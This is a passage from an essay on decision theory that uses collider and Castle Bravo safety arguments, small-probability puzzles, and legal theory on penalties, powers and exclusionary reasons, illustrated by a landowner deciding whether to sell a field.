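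The case for RHIC's safety turned out to have a flaw that experts had missed. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if planets were often destroyed in this way, anyone alive to consider the question would be on one that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using evidence about when planets formed, and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

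The argument about black holes also changed. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), CERN's 2003 safety report relied on the theory that small black holes evaporate. Physicists had meanwhile suggested using colliders to *test* that theory, so critics asked whether CERN was entitled to assume it. In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano offered three lines of defence:

1. Several different theories imply that the black holes would decay almost at once.
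2. If they didn't decay, they would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would then already have produced black holes as dangerous as any the LHC could make.
3. If they neither decayed nor kept a charge, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will naturally last, or would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can see.

Each defence matters only if the ones before it fail. If each had a 1% chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a million. But if there were also a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake that would make all three fail, the combined chance of failure would be at least 1 in 10,000.

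Giddings and Mangano's paper gave no probability of disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. A decision-maker learns almost nothing from such a number. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that the argument fails, and a one in a million chance of disaster if it does. The total probability of disaster is then about 10⁻¹², and it would be almost exactly the same if Mangano had said 10⁻²⁰.

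### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. The usual explanation is that the designers treated lithium-7, the more common isotope in the bomb's fuel, as inert, but it contributed much of the energy. Ord and colleagues use the test as their main example of a model that failed even though the scientists understood the theory.

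That explanation is wrong, according to Bates and Chadwick (2024) in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*. Ord and colleagues' paper therefore seems to contain a factual error, though this hardly counts against their thesis. The true cause is harder to establish, because the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) states that the reasons for the miscalculation were still classified.

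The designers had not ruled out a 15-megaton explosion either. *Castle Bravo*, an official history by Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), quotes a message sent 11 days before the test. The message gave 15 megatons as an upper limit that was "not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". The commander of the scientific group had already based the safety distances for aircraft on a higher figure. Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have saved lives.

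The planners' disastrous mistake was to rule out dangerous fallout on inhabited islands. Before a 10-megaton test in 1952, the authorities evacuated the nearest inhabited atoll. That test left surprisingly little fallout, so for the 1954 tests they decided to avoid evacuations if possible. They expected any dangerous fallout to stay within a sector that began 15 miles wide and pointed downwind, away from inhabited islands. But the cloud from a 7-megaton bomb later in the series was 45 miles across within ten minutes. Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that fallout would have reached the islands even at Bravo's predicted yield.

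The high-altitude winds also differed from the forecast by about ten degrees, which was well within the normal forecast error. The planners' safety margin was therefore smaller than that normal error. About 665 islanders received excessive radiation doses.

| Case | What people ruled out | Grounds | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos report, 1946 | Fusion spreading through the air | Hot air loses energy faster than fusion supplies it | Losses at least 1.6 times gains; first bomb 100 million times too weak |
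| LHC safety studies, 2003–2008 | A collision destroying the Earth | Black holes decay; stars survive stronger collisions | Several lines of defence, but no published probability |
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | Dangerous fallout on inhabited islands | One earlier test and a wind forecast | Smaller than the normal forecast error |

No law of nature ruled out harm to the islanders. The planners relied on a model of one cloud in one day's weather, whereas the other two arguments concerned what the laws of nature allow. The planners also had very little evidence about fallout from bombs of this size, and no second argument in case the first one failed.

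### When leaving an outcome out is harmless

An agent can't eliminate the chance of a flawed argument, but it may be able to show that the flaw wouldn't affect its choice. Suppose it leaves out an outcome and scales up the probabilities of the others, so that the option is worth *V*. If the missing outcome has probability *p* and utility *u*, the option is really worth

(1 − *p*)*V* + *pu*

The error is therefore *p* times the difference between *u* and *V*. Call that difference the stake. If the outcome could result from only one of the options, leaving it out can't change which option is best as long as

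*p* × stake < gap in value between the best two options

For *p*, the agent should use the largest probability it finds credible, including the chance that its argument is flawed. If it leaves out several outcomes, or one outcome that several options could produce, it can safely add up all the products and compare the total with the gap.

Suppose running an experiment is worth 100 units more than cancelling it, and a catastrophe would be a billion units worse than a normal run. The agent can then leave the catastrophe out of its calculation if its probability is below one in ten million.

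| Basis for the estimate | Probability | Probability × stake | Harmless to omit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report's figure at face value | 1 in a billion | 1 | Yes |
| The same report, allowing for a flaw | 1 in a million | 1,000 | No |
| Two independent arguments of this quality | 2 in a billion | 2 | Yes |

In the second row, running the experiment is worth 900 less than cancelling it. The third row assumes that both arguments must fail before the risk rises to one in a thousand. A second argument helps the agent much more here than improving the first one's estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion, which would barely change the total.

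Ord and colleagues apply a similar test to the LHC. The destruction of the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people, the world's population when they wrote. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the probability of disaster must be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had shown this, and that CERN needed more analysis before going ahead. But this limit is hard to meet only if disaster would be fairly likely given a flaw. Someone who thinks that, even then, several more surprises would be needed for a black hole to destroy the Earth could reasonably put the chance far below 0.15%.

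The test also works for small stakes. In Betting on the Past, an agent that counts only lawful outcomes values Bet 1 at −1 and Bet 2 at 1, a gap of 2. The $10 prize in Bet 1 and the $10 penalty in Bet 2 each differ from the value of their bet by 11. If each has probability *p* of coming about lawfully when the agent takes that bet, leaving both out is harmless as long as 22*p* is less than 2, so *p* must be below 1 in 11. For a prize of $10 million, *p* must be below about 2 in 10 million. A causal decision theorist who also gives weight to the *unlawful* ways of winning $10 won't accept these figures, so the test doesn't settle whether to count such outcomes. An agent that has decided not to count them can use the test to work out how much it can doubt the laws and still safely leave them out.

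An omission that is harmless in one decision may not be harmless in another. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) raises this as an objection to excluding states altogether, because an agent that gives a state zero probability won't accept any bet on it. Suppose the agent can stake one cent on a bet that pays $1 million if the physicists' argument turns out to be flawed. If the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, the bet is worth about $1,000, and the agent would be foolish to refuse it just because it ignored the flaw in an earlier decision.

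### Ignoring small probabilities as such

When the stake is large enough, no realistic probability passes the test. Some philosophers conclude that agents should ignore any probability below a threshold, however much is at stake. *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* defends this policy with two puzzles. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected payoff, so the total is infinite. An agent that values money at a constant rate should therefore give up everything it owns to play, although half the time it will win only $2.

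In the other puzzle, Pascal's Mugging, a stranger asks for the agent's wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. The agent doesn't believe the stranger, but for any fixed credence above zero, a large enough promised reward will have a higher expected utility than keeping the wallet. An agent who always maximises expected utility will very probably end up poor this way, and for no good reason. Agents can keep their money by treating very small probabilities as zero.

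Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* gives a different reason for rounding very small probabilities down to zero, which is that our evidence often isn't fine-grained enough to support them. A figure like 10⁻⁴⁰ for the LHC may be an example. But poor evidence doesn't by itself favour zero. In Ord and colleagues' example, the estimate of one in a billion should be raised to one in a million because it is unreliable.

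Pruss (2022) considers the biggest objection to ignoring small probabilities to be that they add up in the long run. Suppose an agent ignores any probability below one in a million, and can save a minute by taking a shortcut that has a 1 in 2 million chance of killing it. It would ignore the danger each time, but if it set out to take the shortcut 2 million times, it would have about a 63% chance of dying before it finished. The agent could avoid this by evaluating all its future trips as one choice, but then whether it ignores a risk depends on how it groups its choices. The harmless-omission test avoids this problem when benefits and harms add up, because repeating a choice multiplies both sides of the comparison by the same number.

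Pruss suggests trimming extreme utilities instead of deleting improbable outcomes. If a very good or very bad outcome is too improbable, the agent assigns it a less extreme utility. The agent still considers the chance of a catastrophe, but not its full severity. This is less drastic than rounding the probability to zero, though the agent still needs a threshold, which Pruss calls "mysterious".

Ignoring small probabilities can't replace a rule about unlawful outcomes. Simone's impossible car had a weight of 0.99 in her causal calculation, so no plausible threshold would have removed it. Repeating an experiment also affects the risk of a rare lawful accident differently from the risk that the physics is wrong. If a lawful accident has an independent one in a million chance of happening on each run, the chance of at least one accident in a million runs is about 63%. But suppose the only danger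 is that the physicists are wrong to think the accident impossible, and there is a one in a thousand chance of this. If they are right, the accident will never happen, so the total risk from a million runs is at most one in a thousand.

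## What legal rules put out of reach and what they only forbid

Nothing ever breaks a law of nature, although physicists can be wrong about what those laws are. A legal rule, however, stays in force even when people break it, as they do every day with statutes against theft. An illegal act can therefore occur while the rule against it is in force, so its outcome normally stays in the decision table.

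Suppose Iris owns a field of farmland. A builder offers her $100,000 for it and a neighbour offers $80,000. A local rule forbids owners to sell farmland to builders and sets a fine of $50,000 for doing so, but the sale would still be valid. Iris has credence 0.3 that she would be fined if she sold to the builder.

| | Officials check (0.3) | Officials don't check (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sells to the builder | 50,000 | 100,000 |
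| Sells to the neighbour | 80,000 | 80,000 |

These columns are proper states as long as Iris's choice doesn't influence whether officials check. Neither column determines which buyer she chooses, and all four outcomes can occur while the rule is in force, so she has no cell to remove. If each dollar is worth one unit of utility, selling to the builder is worth 85,000 and selling to the neighbour 80,000.

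### A penalty as a price

The economist Gary Becker (1968) assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility is higher than what they could get by using their time and resources in other ways. Let *Y* be the income from the offence, including any satisfaction it brings, *f* the money value of the punishment, and *p* the probability of conviction. The expected utility of the offence is then

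*EU* = *p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*)

If every dollar is worth the same to the offender, this reduces to *Y* − *pf*, the gain minus the expected fine. For Iris that is 100,000 − 0.3 × 50,000 = 85,000. The builder offers $20,000 more than the neighbour, so she should sell to the builder unless the expected fine is above $20,000, which with a $50,000 fine requires a probability of conviction above 0.4.

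Halving the probability and doubling the fine leaves the expected fine unchanged, but it can change the decision of someone who dislikes risk. Suppose Iris's utility is the square root of the money she ends up with. Selling to the neighbour then has an expected utility of about 283. Selling to the builder has an expected utility of about 288 with a 30% chance of a $50,000 fine, but about 269 with a 15% chance of a $100,000 fine, so only the rarer, larger fine deters her.

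Offenders who enjoy risk respond more to a change in the probability of conviction than to an equal percentage change in the punishment. Judges often say that offenders respond more to the probability, and Becker points out that, on his model, this implies a taste for risk.

Becker also observes that a government interested only in deterrence could reduce offences "almost at will" by making conviction nearly certain and the punishment greater than the gain. Governments don't do this partly because they would have to pay for the police and courts. Even if nobody broke the rule, breaking it would still be possible, and people would obey because they expected to lose more than they gained by breaking it.

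In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes recommended a similar way of looking at legal rules. He wrote that anyone who wants to know only the law should look at it as a "bad man" would, who cares only about the material consequences. To the bad man, a legal duty is a prediction that a court will make him suffer if he does or omits certain things. Holmes asks what difference it makes to such a man whether he pays a fine or a tax. If Iris thinks this way and is indifferent to risk, a 30% chance of a $50,000 fine is the same to her as a $15,000 tax.

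Holmes says the duty to keep a contract means only that you must pay damages if you don't, except in the relatively few cases where a court will order you to comply and imprison you if you refuse. He also considers rules that nobody could enforce. He had heard the scientist Louis Agassiz say that Germans would rise up if someone added two cents to the price of a glass of beer. A statute that did so, Holmes says, would be "empty words". In Becker's formula, *p* would be zero, so the size of the fine wouldn't matter.

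Holmes used the bad man to help lawyers keep legal and moral ideas apart while they studied the law, not as a model for how to behave. Luban (1997), in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer*, argues that Holmes's taste for radical rhetoric led him to overstate his conclusions. Iris can use the bad man's method to work out what legal consequences she would probably face for the illegal sale, but not to decide whether she ought to make it. The method also fits badly with legal rules that don't work by imposing penalties.

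### Lacking the power to sell

Now suppose Iris discovers that only one witness signed her uncle's will. H. L. A. Hart discusses such wills in *The Variety of Laws*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*. England's Wills Act of 1837 required two witnesses, and a will without them was a "nullity", with no legal effect. Iris's uncle committed no offence by failing to find a second witness. The Act gave him a way to leave his property to whomever he chose, and he didn't follow it. The field therefore went to a cousin, and Iris has never owned it. She can still sign a deed of sale, but signing it won't make the buyer the owner.

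*Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (Hohfeld, 1913) supplies the terms for this difference. A legal *power* is the ability to change a legal relation voluntarily, and its opposite is a *disability*. A *privilege* is the freedom to do something, and its opposite is a *duty* not to do it. Hohfeld's example is a landowner, X, who has promised Y by contract not to sell to Z. X is physically able to sign the papers and has the legal power to make Z the owner, but owes Y a duty not to use that power.

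Power and privilege vary independently, so there are four kinds of seller.

| | The buyer would own the land | The buyer would not own the land |
|---|---|---|
| Free to sign | An ordinary owner | Someone who honestly relies on a void will |
| Under a duty not to sign | An owner who has promised not to sell to this buyer | A fraudster selling someone else's land |

The philosopher Francisco Suárez had made a similar distinction three centuries earlier. He thought that selling something for more than its just price was wrong, but that the sale was still valid.

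Legal powers can be worth money. In another of Hohfeld's examples, A writes to B offering to sell land worth $15,000 for $10,000. B can now bind them both by posting a letter of acceptance. Hohfeld says this power is worth about $5,000 to B, who would lose the power if A withdrew the offer before B accepted.

If Iris knows that her uncle's will is void, she has to change the table. Suppose any buyer would get their money back and she would owe $5,000 in legal costs, but no fine, because no sale would have taken place.

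| | Officials check | Officials don't check |
|---|---|---|
| Signs a deed for the builder | −5,000 | −5,000 |
| Signs a deed for the neighbour | −5,000 | −5,000 |
| Signs nothing | 0 | 0 |

Iris lacks the power to make the builder the owner of the field, so that outcome drops out of her decision table. The cells that held it remain, because she can still sign. She needs to fill them with what signing does achieve, which is less than she hoped. In Betting on the Past, by contrast, P and the laws of nature rule out *taking* Bet 1, so the cell for taking Bet 1 when P is true has no lawful result.

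The difference matters if she is unsure about the will. Suppose she has credence 0.1 that it is void. Signing a deed for the builder is then worth 0.9 × $85,000 + 0.1 × (−$5,000) = $76,000. If she instead treated the void sale like an outcome that breaks a law of nature, removed it and scaled up the rest, she would value signing at $85,000 and see no reason to have a lawyer check the will. In fact, a check is worth up to $500 to her, because it has a one in ten chance of saving her $5,000.

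Hart rejects treating nullity as a small penalty, which might otherwise bring void wills under Becker's model. A penalty is bad for the person who receives it, but someone sued over a contract may be delighted to learn that it is void. Criminal rules are also meant to discourage the conduct they penalise, whereas the rules about wills and contracts leave informal promises without legal force but aren't meant to stop people from making them.

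Hart's best argument is that a rule against assault would still be intelligible without a penalty. But if a will with one witness were just as valid as a will with two, there would be no rule requiring two, and a game in which the ball scored wherever it went would have no scoring rule. In a decision table, a fine is a cost that Iris can subtract from an outcome she has already described, whereas nullity changes which outcome she should describe.

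A legal decision can take effect for a time even if whoever made it lacked the legal power to do so. Hart cites a 1959 Act that let English county courts hear claims for the recovery of land only if its annual value was £100 or less. A judge had no power to make an order about more valuable land, but doing so was no offence, and the order wasn't simply void. Officials would enforce it until a higher court set it aside, because public order would suffer if people could ignore any judgment they thought a court had no power to make. If a court without the necessary power ordered Iris to hand over her field, she should still include losing it in her table.

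### When officials prevent the act

Enforcement can also stop an illegal act before it is completed. Suppose the will is valid after all, and officials examine every sale in advance instead of fining sellers afterwards. They stop 999 out of 1,000 illegal sales. Trying to sell to the builder costs Iris $2,000, and if officials stop her, she can still sell to the neighbour. She ends up with $78,000 if they stop her and $98,000 if they don't, so trying is worth 78,020, compared with 80,000 for selling to the neighbour straight away.

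Iris could safely ignore the chance of success here because it adds only 20 to the value of trying, and the gap between the options without it is 2,000. But if the builder offered $10 million, trying would be worth about 87,900, and ignoring a 1 in 1,000 chance of success would be a mistake.

If the will were void, no offer would have this effect, because Iris couldn't make the builder the owner at any price. Nor would an offer of $10 million for a pump that ran forever without a source of energy, unless she doubted the physics. Effective enforcement can make a forbidden sale as unlikely as either of these outcomes, but its expected value still rises with the amount offered.

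### Refusing to weigh the money

Iris might ignore the builder's offer because she thinks she shouldn't break the rule. She doesn't need to believe that officials would catch her or that the sale would fail.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed an influential account of this kind of reasoning. *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* (Heuer 2023) explains that Raz understands some obligations as "protected reasons". A protected reason combines an ordinary reason to do something with an *exclusionary reason*, which is a reason not to act for reasons of a certain kind. According to Moore's *Requiem for a Concept*, Raz called this the "central new idea concerning practical reason" in his second book.

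On this view, if the local rule binds Iris, it gives her a reason not to sell to the builder and a reason not to act for the sake of the extra $20,000. She therefore leaves the money out of her deliberation instead of weighing it against the rule. In the table, she can cross out the whole row for selling to the builder and choose from the remaining rows. Her credences don't change, so none need scaling up. If a friend asked what would happen if she sold to the builder, she should still say that she would probably get $100,000 and pay no fine.

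An obligation of this kind can still be defeated. In Heuer's example, someone has promised to meet a friend for lunch, but an elderly relative urgently needs help. The relative's need may defeat the promise, even if helping isn't itself an obligation. Similarly, if selling to the builder were the only way for Iris to pay for a relative's urgent treatment, she might reasonably put the row back. But no emergency could give her a reason to put back an outcome she knows would break a law of nature.

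*The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons* argues that deliberation never needs Raz's exclusionary reasons. Noam Gur accepts that there can be reasons about other reasons, but denies that it is reasonable to exclude a valid consideration completely. Someone who accepts these objections could treat the rule as one weighty reason among others. For example, Iris could count breaking it as a loss of 30,000. Selling to the builder would then be worth 55,000, and she would sell to the neighbour.

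These approaches give different results when the price rises. If the builder offers $10 million, Iris will sell if she gives the rule a fixed weight. She won't if the rule excludes financial gain as a reason, although she may still break it to help a relative. Many people would find it strange to refuse $10 million because of a minor planning rule. This suggests that, if Raz is right, the rule doesn't exclude all financial gain. On either approach, she can treat the sale as wrong without pretending that it is impossible.

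### Rules that people can change

Iris could also try to change the rule. Political philosophers face a similar question when they ask whether a reform is feasible. In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith propose two tests, which Hamlin (2017) quotes in full in *Feasibility Four Ways*. The first test is binary, and an agent can feasibly bring about an outcome by some action only if doing so is compatible with every *hard constraint*. The second is a matter of degree, and an outcome is more feasible the more likely the agent is to bring it about by trying, given the *soft constraints*.

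Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, lists logical, conceptual, metaphysical and nomological impossibilities among the hard constraints. These apply to every plan at all times. Soft constraints include the economic system, political institutions and culture. They make some reforms less likely to succeed, but people can wear them down. Lawford-Smith measures the feasibility of an outcome *O* in the second sense as

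*SF*(*O*) = *P*(*O* | the best available action)

The formula takes the agent's action as given, so the agent's own reluctance doesn't make an outcome less feasible. An illegal sale to the builder is just as feasible for Iris even if she is too law-abiding ever to make it. Other people's reluctance does affect feasibility, so if most council members like the ban on selling to builders, that is a soft constraint on her getting it lifted.

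Suppose a campaign would cost Iris $3,000 and have a 25% chance of persuading the council to lift the ban. Without the campaign, the council won't lift it. Both buyers are willing to wait, and she has already ruled out the illegal sale.

| | The council would lift the ban if she campaigned (0.25) | The council would keep the ban anyway (0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Sells to the neighbour now | 80,000 | 80,000 |
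| Campaigns, then makes the best lawful sale | 97,000 | 77,000 |

Campaigning is worth 82,000, so it is better than selling to the neighbour now. Her calculation again includes the builder's $100,000, now as the price of a lawful sale. No campaign could make the pump possible. Technology can also make new things feasible, but without changing the laws of nature. Hamlin says that space flight was out of reach in the early twentieth century given what people knew, although it was never physically impossible.

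Feasibility also depends on who is acting. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, compares a US senator with a small group of volunteers who want to reform American healthcare. The volunteers need time and money to change people's minds, while the senator can make a bill more likely to pass just by voting for it. Similarly, a councillor with the deciding vote could lift the ban on selling to builders much more easily than Iris could.

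David Wiens objects to the distinction between hard and soft constraints because the supply of money, motivation and institutional resources is limited. Silva replies that some institutional limits are hard. For example, a thriving liberal democracy and a ruthless theocracy can't both govern the same people in the same territory. But not every institutional limit is hard. Persuasion or bargaining could overcome the political opposition to healthcare reform, for instance.

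The void will fits neither category neatly. Like a hard constraint, it means that nothing Iris signs today can make a buyer the owner. But it rests on a rule that people made, and it doesn't stop her cousin from selling the field. Lawford-Smith allows for hard constraints that hold only for particular agents at particular times, such as the inability of someone who knows one language to speak another. Iris's inability to transfer the field is similar, and she may be able to remove it sooner than she could learn a language. If her cousin will sell her the field for $60,000, she can buy it and then lawfully sell it to the neighbour for $80,000.
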